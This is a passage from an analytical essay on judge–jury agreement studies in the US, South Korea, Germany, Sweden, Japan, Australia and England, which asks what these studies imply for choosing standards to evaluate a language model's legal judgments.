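The new data also allowed a more direct test of Kalven and Zeisel's conclusion that juries require more proof than judges do. In 2000–2001, both the judge and the jurors rated the strength of the prosecution's evidence from 1 to 7. Eisenberg and colleagues averaged the jurors' ratings for each trial and called 1 and 2 weak, 3 to 5 medium, and 6 and 7 strong.

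In the next table, the first number in each pair is the number of trials in which only the judge would have convicted, and the second is the number in which only the jury convicted.

| Strength of the evidence | By the judge's rating | By the jurors' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 and 5 | 9 and 2 |
| Medium | 35 and 10 | 37 and 10 |
| Strong | 15 and 1 | 2 and 3 |

In the top and bottom rows, the answer depends on whose rating one uses, and it is easy to see why. A judge who thinks the evidence is weak will usually acquit, so if there is a disagreement in that row it will nearly always be because the jury convicted. Sorting by the jurors' rating turns this around. A researcher with only one side's ratings could be badly misled by such cases. But in the medium cases, where most of the disagreements occurred, the judge was about three and a half times as likely as the jury to be the one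 convicting alone, and this was so on either rating. Eisenberg and colleagues infer that judges have a lower conviction threshold. (A sentence in the article's conclusion says "higher", which must be a slip, since everything before it points the other way.)

Alternatively, judges and juries may demand the same amount of proof, but judges may tend to find the same testimony more convincing. This would also produce more convictions by judges in the middle row, whoever did the rating. The counts in the article let us test the two explanations by comparing each side's verdicts with its own ratings. Judges would have convicted in 116 of the 149 trials where they thought the evidence was medium (78%), while jurors convicted in 91 of the 149 where they thought it was medium (61%). Judges also did not find the evidence much stronger overall, rating it as strong in 39% of trials, compared with 35%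 for jurors. This favours a real difference in thresholds, at least if judges and jurors mean roughly the same thing by a "4".

Eisenberg and colleagues estimated the difference with regression models that adjusted for the strength of the evidence, the make-up of the jury, certain charges and the court. Having a judge decide instead of a jury still raised the probability of conviction by at least 12%. The result also held in nearly all the models that used the prosecutor's or defence lawyer's view of the evidence instead of the judge's and jurors'. The difference was statistically solid in Washington, less so in Los Angeles, too uncertain to rely on in the Bronx, and absent in Maricopa County.

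There is little evidence for the obvious rival explanation, that juries disagree with judges because they are confused. Judge and jury agreed in 76% of trials in which the judge thought the evidence simple and 81% in which the judge thought it moderately complex. The rate fell to 54% for highly complex evidence, but there were only 13 such trials. The complexity of the law made little difference, with agreement at 78%, 77% and 72% as it increased. (All these rates leave out hung juries.) Heuer and Penrod likewise found no significant link between agreement and the complexity of the evidence, the complexity of the law or the quantity of information. These studies don't show how juries would cope with an exceptionally difficult fraud trial, because they included hardly any such trials.

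The ratings of the evidence also have problems. Jurors gave theirs after the verdict, and those who had just acquitted someone may well have remembered the evidence as weaker than it seemed during the trial. Judges rated the evidence as weak in 26 trials, yet said they would have convicted in seven of them, and the jury convicted in all seven. Some of those judges may have ticked the wrong end of the scale.

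A more serious puzzle is that jurors, when asked directly, don't claim to need more proof than judges do. Eisenberg and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which Simon and Mahan asked 106 judges and 25 jurors to express "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability. The judges' answers came to 89% and the jurors' to 79%. Under the formula that links a threshold to the relative harm of the two mistakes, the judges' figure implies that a wrongful conviction is about eight times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and the jurors' figure implies that it is not quite four times as bad. But the jurors gave nearly the same figure, 77%, for the civil standard, which suggests that they didn't clearly understand what the numbers meant, so their answers may not deserve much weight.

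A jury may also have a higher threshold for conviction than its individual members. A judge who leans slightly towards guilt can convict, but a juror who leans that way must still persuade the others. *Jury* mentions some evidence that when jurors in a criminal case are evenly divided on their first vote, the reasonable-doubt rule makes an acquittal more likely than a conviction. Twelve jurors with the same individual threshold as the judge could therefore acquit more often than the judge would, just because of how they decide together. If so, a survey of individual jurors or members of the public would be a poor substitute for real jury verdicts as a reference standard.

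If judges and juries read each case the same way and differed only in how much doubt they tolerated, a model that could estimate the strength of the evidence could match either one by changing its threshold for conviction. Nobody would need separate answer keys for the facts. Farrell and Givelber tried to find out whether juries also respond to different things than judges do.

### What moved juries more than judges

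In *The American Jury*, the judges explained their juries' behaviour, often by pointing to the jurors' values. Farrell and Givelber were able to study the same question using the jurors' own answers from 289 of the 2000–2001 trials, leaving out hung juries. In an earlier article on the same data, *Judges and Juries*, they had looked at whether anyone besides the defendant testified for the defence, whether the defendant had a criminal record, and whether he had turned down a plea bargain because he said he was innocent. They concluded that these three things affected juries but made little difference to judges.

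The percentages in their later article suggest something milder.

| Defendant or defence | Judge would acquit | Jury acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Has a criminal record | 17% | 26% |
| Has no criminal record | 27% | 48% |
| No defence witness, or only the defendant | 14% | 18% |
| Another defence witness | 24% | 41% |
| No refusal of a plea on grounds of innocence | 13% | 21% |
| Refused a plea, claiming innocence | 29% | 44% |

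A clean record, a defence witness and a claim of innocence each raised the jury's acquittal rate by about 23 percentage points. The judge's rate also rose, but by less: 10 points for a clean record, 10 for a defence witness and 16 for a claim of innocence. A difference in thresholds for conviction would explain some of this gap by itself, because a jury that is already closer to acquitting needs less persuasion.

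The last pair of rows is the most intriguing, since jurors would not normally have known that the defendant had refused a plea bargain, let alone why. Some defendants presumably insist on their innocence because they are innocent, and others because they think the prosecution's case is weak. Either way, the jury was responding to something in the courtroom that was correlated with the claim of innocence. This does not prove that juries are better than judges at spotting innocent people, because when Farrell and Givelber took the other factors into account, a claim of innocence predicted trials in which judge and jury both acquitted, but not those in which only the jury did.

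A clean record was the best predictor of a jury acquitting when the judge would have convicted. Juries did so in 30% of the trials of defendants without a record and in 13.5% of the others. Farrell and Givelber class the record as evidence, which is defensible because someone who has never been in trouble may be less likely to have committed this crime. But jurors may also feel that a first offender deserves another chance, which is a value judgment. Gastwirth and Sinclair, who reanalysed Kalven and Zeisel's data in 2004, found that the judges of the 1950s tended to report sympathetic juries when the defendant had no record, so sympathy may explain some of the acquittals that Farrell and Givelber's classification attributes to evidence.

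The questionnaire measured values directly. Jurors rated how fair they thought the law was in their case, how fair the legally correct outcome would be, how much sympathy they felt for the defendant, and how much they had worried about what a conviction would do to him. Farrell and Givelber averaged each jury's answers on scales from 1 to 7.

Juries thought the law least fair when they acquitted and the judge would have convicted, as one would expect if conscience influenced their verdicts. Their average score for unfairness was 2.80 in those trials, compared with 2.22 when judge and jury agreed on conviction. But it was almost as high, at 2.74, when the jury convicted and the judge would have acquitted, so lenient juries were not the only ones unhappy with the law. Contrary to what Kalven and Zeisel would have predicted, jurors expressed more sympathy for and worry about defendants they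 had convicted than those they had acquitted.

Farrell and Givelber suggest that the timing of the question may explain that last result. The jurors filled in the form after the verdict, and those who had just acquitted a defendant had no reason to worry about what prison would do to him. The question may have measured how jurors felt about their verdict rather than what led them to it, so the result can't show that sympathy plays no part.

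Farrell and Givelber also tested the liberation hypothesis, the idea that doubt about the evidence frees jurors to follow their values. If it is right, values should matter most when jurors find a case close. Juries agreed with the judge in 59% of the trials they thought close and 91% of those they thought clear. Yet in the close trials, jurors' views about the law and the defendant did not significantly predict acquittals the judge disagreed with, and only the defendant's lack of a criminal record did. When the judge found the case close, however, jurors' doubts about the fairness of the law did predict such acquittals. Farrell and Givelber conclude that juries acquit in close cases because the prosecution has failed to persuade them, not because they turn to sentiment.

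Their statistics are less decisive than that conclusion. The estimated effect of thinking the law unfair was 0.70 in the cases that judges found close and 0.35 in the cases that juries found close, and each estimate has a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of about 0.3. The first estimate is statistically significant and the second isn't, but they are too imprecise to show that the two effects differ. Only 49 juries in the whole sample acquitted when the judge would have convicted, and dividing them into close and clear cases leaves few in each group. Farrell and Givelber also acknowledge that jurors' feelings may influence how strong the evidence seems to them without their noticing. A juror who dislikes a law might sincerely report that the witness was unconvincing.

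In one small group of trials, judges and juries do seem to have disagreed over values. In Washington, judge and jury agreed in only four of 12 weapons cases. Eisenberg and colleagues note that such cases may involve no victim or damaged property, and that weapons charges in many places carry mandatory sentences, which jurors may think unfair if they know about them. Leroy Reed's jurors were considering a weapons charge. Twelve trials are weak evidence, but an average over all felonies could hide a few offences in which jurors object to the law itself.

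On balance, the newer data weaken the claim that juries who disagree with judges usually do so out of conscience, but they don't show that this is rare. The evidence that judges and juries require different amounts of proof is better, because it comes from verdicts and ratings rather than people's accounts of their own motives.

### Civil trials again

In the civil trials of the 1950s, judges and juries disagreed about as often as in criminal trials, but neither favoured plaintiffs more than the other. Later civil studies gave similar results. According to Farrell and Givelber, Heuer and Penrod found no particular direction of disagreement in civil trials, although Heuer and Penrod had found juries much more lenient than judges in criminal trials.

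Arizona began to let civil jurors discuss the evidence among themselves during the trial instead of waiting until the end. To test the change, Hannaford, Hans and Munsterman (2000), in *Permitting Jury Discussions During Trial*, randomly assigned trials to allow or forbid these discussions, and collected questionnaires from judges, jurors, lawyers and the parties. Judges agreed with the verdicts about equally often in both groups, and in 77% of trials overall, close to the figure for civil trials in the 1950s. In a 1991 survey of Georgia judges about negligence cases, 87% said their experience was much the same as that of Kalven and Zeisel's judges, and another 10% reported even more agreement. Such recollections are weaker evidence than a verdict written down during a trial, since a judge may remember the surprising juries and forget the rest, or the reverse.

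Farrell and Givelber point out that civil law often invites the decision-maker to consult values openly, for instance when it asks whether someone behaved unreasonably or a product was unreasonably dangerous. Yet judges and juries don't disagree more in civil trials than in criminal ones, as one might expect if values were the main thing that divided them. The different standards of proof explain the civil results more easily.

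## Courts where judges and lay people both decide the same case

Goldstein's objection that a judge's hypothetical verdict has no consequences doesn't apply to South Korean courts, where a jury gives its verdict on a defendant and professional judges then pass a real judgment on the same person. In the mixed courts of Germany, Japan and the Scandinavian countries, professionals and lay people vote together. But in all these courts the two groups influence each other before anyone records a result, so the agreement figures are harder to interpret than they look.

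### South Korea's advisory jury

South Korea has had juries since 2008. Their verdicts are only advisory, mainly because a binding verdict might have conflicted with the constitutional right to trial by a judge (Lee and Woo, 2016, *Judge-Jury Interaction in Deliberation*).

Three judges run the trial, with five, seven or nine jurors. The jurors first deliberate alone. If they all agree, that is their verdict. If they don't, they must hear the judge's view of the evidence before they continue, and if they still can't all agree, they decide by simple majority. A majority of the jurors can also ask to hear from the judge earlier. The judge may not tell them whether the defendant is guilty, but can discuss the case at length without stating a verdict. After a guilty verdict, the jurors discuss the sentence with the judges and give their opinions on it.

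The judges then decide the case. They need not follow the jury on either the verdict or the sentence, according to the Supreme Court of Korea's guide to the courts. If they depart from the jury's verdict, they must explain why to the defendant and in the written judgment.

*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases: The First Three Years of the Korean Jury System* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2013) compares the judge's and jury's decisions in all the jury trials from that period. Each figure is a percentage of trials. With an odd number of jurors and a simple majority there should be no hung juries, so how to count them is not a problem.

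| | Jury acquits | Jury convicts |
|---|---|---|
| Court acquits | 21.1% | 1.2% |
| Court convicts | 7.4% | 70.3% |

The court and jury agreed in 91.4% of trials. The jury was more lenient in about six out of seven disagreements, much as in the American studies. Lee and Woo's yearly counts add up to 321 trials for these three years, so the court and jury disagreed in fewer than 30 trials, and the court acquitted someone the jury had convicted in only about four.

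Korean judges were more likely to accept a jury's conviction than its acquittal. They convicted about a quarter of the defendants whom juries had acquitted (7.4 out of 28.5 in the table), but acquitted fewer than 2% of those whom juries had convicted.

Korea's agreement rate has stayed high. Lee and Woo give 92.8% for the 1,464 jury trials held up to the end of 2014, and in 97 of the 105 mismatches the jury had acquitted and the court convicted. The journalist 신 (Shin) reported Supreme Court figures for the first nine years that put the national rate at 93.1%. Court and jury agreed in all 66 trials in the city of Cheongju, but in only 137 of 161 (85.1%) in nearby Daejeon. A perfect record in 66 trials can occasionally happen by chance. Daejeon's result is harder to explain that way, since it had 24 mismatches and would have had about 11 at the national rate. Shin took Cheongju's record as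 a sign of how much its judges trusted their jurors, which is a natural reading of a Korean agreement rate but not of an American one.

### Why 91% in Korea is not better than 75% in America

Unlike the American judges, Korean judges know the jury's verdict when they rule, and they may have good reasons to follow it.

In October 2026, for example, a court in Changwon tried a driver who had hit and killed a man in his eighties as he crossed against a red light before dawn. All seven jurors voted to acquit, on the ground that a driver who keeps to the speed limit and has a green light need not expect someone to walk out. The court also acquitted him, saying that it respected the verdict in view of the purpose of jury trials, which is to give the courts democratic legitimacy and public trust, according to 세계일보's *교통사고 치사 혐의 운전자, 국민참여재판서 ‘무죄’*. The trial counts as a full agreement whether or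 not the judges would have acquitted him without the jury's verdict.

Courts can defer to much narrower verdicts than that one. In June 2026 seven jurors decided three sets of charges against a former vice-governor of Gyeonggi province. They acquitted him 7–0 on two and convicted him 4–3 of giving false testimony to parliament. The court convicted him on that charge too, and mentioned the need to respect the jurors' opinion, as 오마이뉴스's *'술은 없었다'와 '모르겠다' 사이* reported. His lawyers have appealed. (On one of the other charges the court threw out the prosecution altogether instead of acquitting, so anyone counting matches would have to decide whether that is one.)

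Deference to juries could add a lot to Korea's published agreement rate. Suppose that judges and juries there would privately agree in 75% of trials, which is about the American rate, and that the court adopts the jury's verdict in two-thirds of the rest. The published rate would then be 75% plus 16.7%, or nearly 92%. It would be about the same if they privately agreed in 92% of trials and the court never deferred, so readers can't use the published figures to tell the two situations apart.

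Judges also influence juries. *엇갈렸던 배심원→만장일치 '진통'* (김, 2026) describes the trial of a musical actor accused of abusing his authority to have sex with a graduate student. Some of the seven jurors at first favoured acquittal. They asked the court to explain the legal issues further, and afterwards all seven voted to convict. The presiding judge said that most of them had already favoured conviction, so the explanation made the verdict unanimous but probably didn't change the outcome. With a jury split 4–3, the same conversation might decide the outcome. Lee and Woo suggest that such conversations may account for part of the high match rate.

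Korean jurors must hear from the judge when they are divided, which may explain one difference from the American data. American judges and juries disagree much more in close cases than in clear ones, but Kim and colleagues found that neither the strength nor the complexity of the evidence made a systematic difference to agreement in Korea. Close cases are presumably the ones that divide jurors, so if hearing from the judge pulls jurors towards the judge's view, it would raise agreement in the cases where agreement would otherwise be lowest. This is only a guess, because the sample had few disagreements to analyse.

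In South Korea, a case gets a jury only if the defendant asks for one and the court agrees. Over 18 years, defendants asked in only 3.6% of eligible cases, and courts turn down about a quarter of those requests, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Like an ugly duckling'*. Judges often refuse in sexual offence cases, to protect the victim's privacy, and in complicated financial cases. In 2025, juries sat in 0.34% of eligible cases. Defendants who ask for a jury probably dispute the charge more often than others do, which should lower agreement between judges and juries, but excluding the most technical cases might raise it.

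Korean trials could supply test questions for a language model, since they come with a jury's vote and a court's reasoned judgment on the same facts, but the two decisions can influence each other, so a model scored against one is partly being scored against the other. A cleaner method could build on Lee and Woo's own research. Their team followed 38 real trials in which "shadow" jurors, either spare candidates from jury selection or volunteers, sat through the whole trial and deliberated in a separate room, where a judge joined them when they needed advice. The team filmed them to study how well they reasoned. A researcher who also recorded how each of them would vote before the judge came in would have a lay opinion on a real trial that no professional had yet shaped.

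### Acquittals in Korean sexual offence trials

The newest official figures have caused an argument about whether Korean juries are too lenient with men accused of sexual offences. From 2022 to the middle of 2026, courts acquitted in 38 of the 84 sexual offence cases they tried with a jury (45.2%), compared with 4.23% of such cases in ordinary trials. A member of parliament obtained the figures from the Supreme Court, and the journalist 박 reported them in *'제자 성폭행' 남경주, 무죄 노리다 음주운전 정황까지 들통*. The gap was smaller from 2008 to 2017, when the acquittal rates were 18% in jury trials and 2.4% in ordinary trials, as Cho reported in *So Byeong-cheol*.

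The headline of 이데일리's *성범죄자 유리한 국민참여재판* (2026) describes jury trials as favourable to sex offenders, and the article reports that some serving judges want to keep sex-offence cases away from juries as far as possible. These numbers are poor evidence that Korean jurors are more reluctant than judges to convict on a complainant's word, though that may be true.

Professional judges pronounced all 38 acquittals. They could have convicted in any of those cases, as courts did with about a quarter of the defendants whom juries acquitted in the early years, so if the acquittals were wrong, the judges share the blame. The two groups of cases also differ greatly. A Korean defendant who confesses still goes through a trial but has little reason to ask for a jury, so the 4.23% covers many cases in which nobody disputed guilt. A fair comparison would include only contested trials and match them by charge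 and kind of evidence.

Korean prosecutors seem unhappier with jury trials. Cho reports that between 2008 and 2019 they appealed in 48.6% of them, compared with 28.6% of ordinary trials. Unlike American prosecutors, they can appeal against an acquittal. More acquittals will lead to more appeals by the prosecution, so the difference doesn't show that the juries were wrong.

The success rate of those appeals would be more useful, but it would also be hard to interpret. The Korean Supreme Court has told appeal courts to be especially careful about examining further evidence when a jury has unanimously acquitted, according to the law firm Daeryun Law's *Citizen Participation Trial*. Appeal courts might therefore uphold an acquittal partly because a jury had supported it.

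### Mixed courts

A mixed court announces a single decision for its judges and lay members together, so researchers have to find another way to learn what the lay members thought.

In Germany, a mid-level criminal case goes before one professional judge and two lay judges, and more serious cases go before a larger panel, such as three professionals and two lay judges. Professional and lay judges have equal votes on both guilt and sentence, and a conviction needs two-thirds of the votes. On the small panel, the two lay judges can outvote the professional to convict or to acquit. On the five-person panel, a conviction takes four votes, so the two lay judges can block it if they both vote to acquit, but they can't convict by themselves.

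The early study of these courts is *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Courts* (1972), by the law professor Gerhard Casper and Hans Zeisel, who had also studied American juries. The professional judges' accounts of deliberations showed that lay judges had changed the verdict on guilt in only about 1.4% of cases and the sentence in about 6%. In Zeisel's earlier study, American juries had disagreed with the judge in more than a fifth of trials.

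Ordinary Germans may think no more like judges than ordinary Americans do, even if they seem to disagree with judges less often. Germany, like Korea, tries defendants who have confessed, and in those cases there is usually only the sentence to disagree about. The professional judge has also read the case file, which the lay judges traditionally have not, and so starts the discussion knowing more than they do. Casper and Zeisel also relied on professional judges to report how often lay judges had changed the professionals' minds or outvoted them, which professionals may not always notice or like to admit.

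Voting also hides disagreement, even when no judge persuades another. On a panel of one professional and two lay judges, the lay judges change the result only if both disagree with the professional in the same case. If each, deciding alone, would disagree with the professional in 20% of cases, and their disagreements were unrelated, both would disagree in only 4% of cases (20% of 20%). Real lay judges hear the same evidence and would tend to have the same doubts, so the true figure would be higher, but much of their disagreement would still not show in the results.

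Swedish courts are more open about disagreement. A district court normally has one professional judge and three lay judges, whom the political parties nominate, and a tied vote is decided in favour of the more lenient side. Judges who disagree can record a dissent. They do so in only a few per cent of cases, so they again appear to agree almost all the time.

In *Politics in the Courtroom*, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2019) tested whether lay judges influence verdicts, which is hard to tell from those unanimous votes. The district court in Gothenburg assigned lay judges to cases at random, so lay judges from different parties should have heard similar cases. Any large difference in the verdicts then had to come from the lay judges. Defendants with Arabic-sounding names were convicted substantially more often when the panel included a lay judge from the far-right Sweden Democrats. In cases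 with a female victim, convictions rose when the panel included one from the Left Party.

So lay members changed results much more than the small number of dissents would suggest. The study also found signs that lay judges switched their votes when these could no longer affect the outcome, so that the panel would be unanimous. A recorded vote in a mixed court is therefore not a reliable guide to what the person who cast it believed. (It is also worrying evidence about what lay judges can bring into a courtroom besides the conscience of the community.)

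Lay opinion is even harder to observe in Japan. Since 2009, its courts have tried the most serious crimes before a panel that normally has three professional judges and six lay people. A conviction needs a majority that includes at least one member of each group. The courts had received 20,167 defendants for these trials by the end of 2025, according to their official statistics, *裁判員裁判の実施状況について*. But a lay member who reveals how the panel voted commits a crime, so nobody can use these trials to count how often the two groups disagreed.

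Since 2009, panels with lay members have tended to punish some sexual offences more severely than judges alone did before. In one well-known case, a couple's small daughter died after abuse. Prosecutors asked for ten years in prison for each parent, and the mixed court gave each of them fifteen. In 2014 the Supreme Court cut this to ten years for the father and eight for the mother, because the lower court had not given good enough reasons for going so far beyond the usual range. At least one professional judge must have voted for the fifteen-year sentences too, so the case does not show a simple split between the public and professional judges.

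A model scored against German or Japanese verdicts would be compared with a compromise between judges and lay people, probably one closer to the judges' view. Those verdicts could serve as a standard for how mixed courts decide, but not for how lay people would decide on their own.

### When jurors choose the sentence

Jurors in most countries decide only whether the defendant is guilty, and the judge decides the punishment. A researcher can therefore ask the jurors what sentence they would give before they learn the judge's, and comparing the two avoids much of the trouble with mixed courts.

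Kate Warner and colleagues compared jurors' sentences with judges' in the Australian state of Tasmania, and published the results in *Public Judgement on Sentencing* (2011). After a guilty verdict, they invited the jurors to stay while the lawyers argued about the sentence. The jurors then wrote down the sentence they would have chosen. Later the researchers sent them the judge's sentence and reasons and asked what they thought of them. Jurors from 138 trials responded.

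Just over half of the jurors chose a more lenient sentence than the judge did. After learning the judge's sentence, 90% called it very or fairly appropriate. A later study in the state of Victoria also found that jurors tended to be more lenient than the judge.

By contrast, when pollsters ask people about sentencing in general terms, most say that the courts are too soft. The Tasmanian study largely rules out the explanation that jurors are gentler than the people who answer polls, because its jurors answered the same general questions much as the public does in representative surveys. The same people could think that courts were too lenient in general and also choose a lighter sentence than the judge for the one offender whose whole trial they had watched.

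Presumably people asked about a "violent offender" in a poll imagine one of the worst cases from the news. A juror has seen the defendant, heard what led up to the offence, and perhaps listened to his mother give evidence.

Jurors could choose whether to take part in the study, so those who stayed on may have been unusually thoughtful or sympathetic. Goldstein's objection applies here to the jurors rather than the judges, because the jurors' answers had no consequences. Just over half of the jurors wanted a more lenient sentence than the judge's, so many wanted one that was as severe or more severe.

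The Korean evidence on sentences is more limited. In the trial of the actor, four of the seven jurors wanted a suspended sentence and three wanted prison, and the court gave him 18 months in prison. Lee and Woo report that in 89.3% of trials up to 2014, the court's sentence was within two years of what most of the jurors had suggested, but two years is a wide margin when the sentence itself may be only three years. The Korean jurors had also discussed the sentence with the judges beforehand, unlike the Tasmanian jurors.

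To test whether a model's moral judgment about punishment matches the community's, one could poll the public or ask people who know the whole case. The findings from Tasmania suggest that these two methods might give opposite answers about whether the model is too harsh. Asking people who know the whole case seems much better if the model will judge particular cases.

### Why conviction rates don't measure agreement

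Comparing the conviction rates that courts publish for bench trials and jury trials, as Goldstein had wanted, can mislead readers about whether judges or juries are stricter. The federal courts of the United States are an example.

In *Why Are Federal Judges So Acquittal Prone?* (2005), law professor Andrew Leipold reported that federal juries convicted about 84% of the defendants they tried between 1989 and 2002, while federal judges sitting alone convicted about 55%. Taken at face value, these rates reverse the main finding of the questionnaire studies, that judges were more inclined than juries to convict.

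But the two groups of defendants differed. When a federal defendant has a right to a jury, a judge tries the case alone only if the defendant gives up that right and both the prosecution and the judge consent. A lawyer whose client has a good technical defence, such as a gap in the legal definition of the crime, may well prefer a judge who will follow the argument. A lawyer with a likeable client and a weak case would rather have a jury. Judges also try petty offences, which carry no right to a jury.

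Choices of this kind can reverse the comparison completely. Suppose that there are two sorts of case, and that judges are stricter than juries in both:

| | Judge convicts | Jury convicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | 90% | 85% |
| Case with a good technical defence | 50% | 40% |

If 90 of every 100 bench trials involve a good technical defence, but only five of every 100 jury trials do, judges will convict in 54% of their trials and juries in about 83% of theirs. These invented numbers are close to the federal figures, even though every defendant in the example would have had a better chance of acquittal with a jury.

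This doesn't prove that federal judges are stricter than juries. Leipold seriously considered whether they had become more willing to acquit than juries, and his figures come from a different period and different courts than the questionnaire studies. The conviction rates are consistent with either explanation. To find out which is true, a researcher needs both decisions on the same case, or something like the random assignment in Gothenburg.

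The Korean sexual offence figures have the same weakness, though in Korea jury trials had the higher acquittal rate. In both countries, defendants who chose the less common kind of trial were acquitted more often, as one would expect if people with a strong defence think harder about who should hear it.

### The argument in England and Wales

England and Wales came close to moving many cases from juries to judges. In late 2025 David Lammy, then Justice Secretary, proposed ending jury trial for most criminal cases. Under the version that went to parliament, juries would still have tried the most serious crimes, such as murder and rape, and other cases with a likely sentence of more than three years. A single judge would have tried the rest of the Crown Court's cases, as LBC's *Government scraps controversial plans to curb jury trials* describes.

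His successor, Alex Norris, dropped most of this. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) announced the change on 4 October. Judges will still sit alone in some long and technical fraud and financial cases, according to Legal Cheek's *Jury trial curbs scaled back in government u-turn* (2026). The House of Commons passed the amended bill in mid-October.

Many defendants would still lose their jury. The bill removes their right to insist on one for offences that either the Crown Court or a lower magistrates' court can try, and it lets magistrates impose longer sentences. Rutherford's *Jury trials are still under threat* reports a government estimate that these changes would together move 5,500 jury trials to magistrates' courts.

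Both sides argued mainly about delay and fairness. Ministers pointed to a backlog of nearly 81,000 Crown Court cases and to victims who wait years for a trial. Parliament's Justice Committee replied that the government should have produced more concrete evidence that trials without juries would save time. In Barrister Magazine's *‘Justice prevails’*, the Bar Council, which represents barristers, said that women, older people, and Black and mixed-race people choose jury trial more often than others do, so removing the choice could worsen existing inequalities.

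Studies of how often judges and juries agree seem to have played little part in this argument, although a defendant might first ask whether the verdict would change. The American agreement rates could have given only a rough answer, because they compare a jury with a judge, and most of the defendants affected by the amended bill would go before magistrates.

Most magistrates are volunteers rather than professional judges. They sit in twos or threes, get about ten days of training before they start, and spend at least 13 days a year in court. Rutherford describes them as largely older and white, with over 90% from white-collar careers. Moving a burglary case from a jury to magistrates therefore often means moving it from one group of lay people to another. The two groups would not necessarily agree, and a researcher who scored a model against magistrates' decisions would be using a lay standard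 very different from a jury.

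## Experiments that give judges and lay people the same case

Broeder thought juries adjusted damages to what the defendant could afford, because their awards exceeded the judge's figure by more when a railroad had to pay than when an individual did. But railroads differ from individuals in more than wealth. Jurors may, for example, expect a railroad to know more about the dangers of trains than a motorist knows about the dangers of his car. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by describing an accident with the same injury and carelessness to everyone, but telling some people that the defendant is a company and others that he is a rich man. According to MacCoun (2005), in *Comparing Legal Factfinders*, the supposed effect of "deep pockets" on compensation apparently comes from other differences between corporations and people.

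When judges and lay people read the same written case, researchers can see which details affect each group's decisions. Neither group knows the other's verdict, whereas Korean judges hear the jury's verdict before ruling, and no defendant has chosen between a judge and a jury. Other researchers can also reuse a written case. For example, an experiment about a war-crimes appeal was first given to judges and later to language models.

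### What an experiment leaves out

People in these experiments usually read a few pages or hear a short recording. They mostly decide alone, and nobody goes to prison or pays anything as a result.

The shortness of the case materials may matter less than one would expect. MacCoun cites a 1999 review of twenty years of research with mock jurors (people who act as jurors in a made-up or re-enacted case). It found little sign that the results depended on whether the case was presented on paper, tape or video, or on whether the participants were students or other members of the public. This gives some support for using short materials to study lay people, but less for using them to study judges, whose advantage might lie in handling a long and messy trial. Vidmar (2011), in *The Psychology of Trial Judging*, notes that a fact judges should ignore is only one of many in a real trial, where lawyers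 on both sides argue about what the evidence means. A one-page case may therefore exaggerate that fact's influence.

People also wouldn't necessarily demand more proof if a real person might go to prison. The threshold for conviction is *k*/(*k* + 1), where *k* is how many times worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal. In a real trial both mistakes do harm, since a jury may imprison an innocent man or release a violent one. If each mistake becomes a hundred times worse, *k* stays the same and so does the threshold. MacCoun makes this point without the formula, and sees no particular reason to expect real consequences to increase the harm of one mistake more than the other.

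The few direct tests don't settle whether mock jurors decide as they would in a real case. Researchers have compared mock jurors with people who believed they were trying a real case, and MacCoun reports that the mock jurors were more lenient in some studies, less lenient in others and no different in the rest. When he wrote in 2005, nobody had tested the question since 1986.

### A difference doesn't show who was right

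*Evaluating Juries by Comparison to Judges* (Robbennolt, 2005) reviewed research that compared judges with juries. MacCoun, who commented on the review, had found only two experiments that compared judges and jurors directly in 1993, and the review showed considerable progress since then. His main point was that a direct comparison can show that judges and lay people differ, but not which of them did better. Researchers can check a radiologist's diagnosis against the tumour, but they can rarely check a verdict, because the courts would hardly need a trial if there were an independent way to find out what happened. MacCoun added that one can't assume the judges' answer is better, "unless perhaps the judgment involves a narrow legal technicality."

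An experimenter can get around this by testing both groups against the same rule of good reasoning. If the law says to ignore a certain fact, for example, people who read it should decide, on average, the same way as people who didn't. If they don't, the fact has affected their decisions, and the experimenter can tell this without knowing who should have won the case. MacCoun welcomed this approach but noted that such rules test only how well people draw inferences, not whether a decision represents the community or whether the public will accept it as fair.

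### Mistakes that judges share

In a bench trial, a judge who rules that evidence is inadmissible (that the law doesn't allow its use) may then have to decide the case as if he had never heard it. Landsman and Rakos (1994), in *A preliminary inquiry into the effect of potentially biasing information*, tested whether judges are better at this than other people by giving judges and lay people the same invented lawsuit over a product. One group never saw the inadmissible information, a second saw it, and a third saw it along with an instruction to disregard it.

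The information affected the decisions of both judges and lay people, and Vidmar reports that the instruction to disregard it made no difference to either group. Both groups failed by the rule of reasoning above. This is better evidence than a comparison of verdicts alone, because judges and lay people who reached the same decision might both have been right.

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) followed this with a series of experiments on judges. In most of them, the judges could not put aside forbidden information, such as a conversation between a lawyer and client, an alleged rape victim's sexual history, or a sum one side had demanded in settlement talks. But they could set the information aside when it came from an unlawful search or an inadmissible confession. Perhaps they had more practice at this, since American judges often apply detailed rules about searches and confessions.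 The experiments can't show that lay people would have done worse, because no lay people took part.

Numbers that should not matter can also influence how much judges award in damages. In another experiment that Vidmar describes, judges decided how much to award for a personal injury. American federal courts can hear some of these cases only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and half the judges first had to rule on a claim that this case fell short. Most of them rejected the claim, but this group still awarded significantly less than the judges who hadn't heard the $75,000 figure. Bornstein and Greene (2011), in *Jury Decision Making*, write that jurors also rely on the figures they hear at trial when they don't know what an injury is worth, and give this as one reason for not treating judges as a gold standard.

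The moral quality of an outcome can also change what people believe about someone's state of mind. In a well-known example, the head of a company starts a programme that he knows will harm the environment, and says he cares only about profit. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme will help the environment instead and he is just as indifferent, most people say he did not help it intentionally. Criminal law needs a judgment of intention that doesn't depend on how bad the result was, since intention often separates a serious crime from a lesser one. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) gave similar cases to professional judges in France. The judges showed the same pattern, and the worse the harm, the more willing they were to call it intentional.

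So legal training does not generally protect people against these errors. If judges' answers were the standard in such cases, a model that repeated the judges' errors would be marked correct.

### When the rule itself is in dispute

One of the two experiments that MacCoun had found by 1993 is harder to interpret, because people disagree about whether the participants made a mistake. The psychologist Gary Wells (1992) asked whether people would hold a bus company responsible for an accident based on statistics alone. In his case, a bus hits a woman's dog and drives off. In one version, the evidence is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses on that road. In another, a source that is right 80% of the time identifies the bus as blue.

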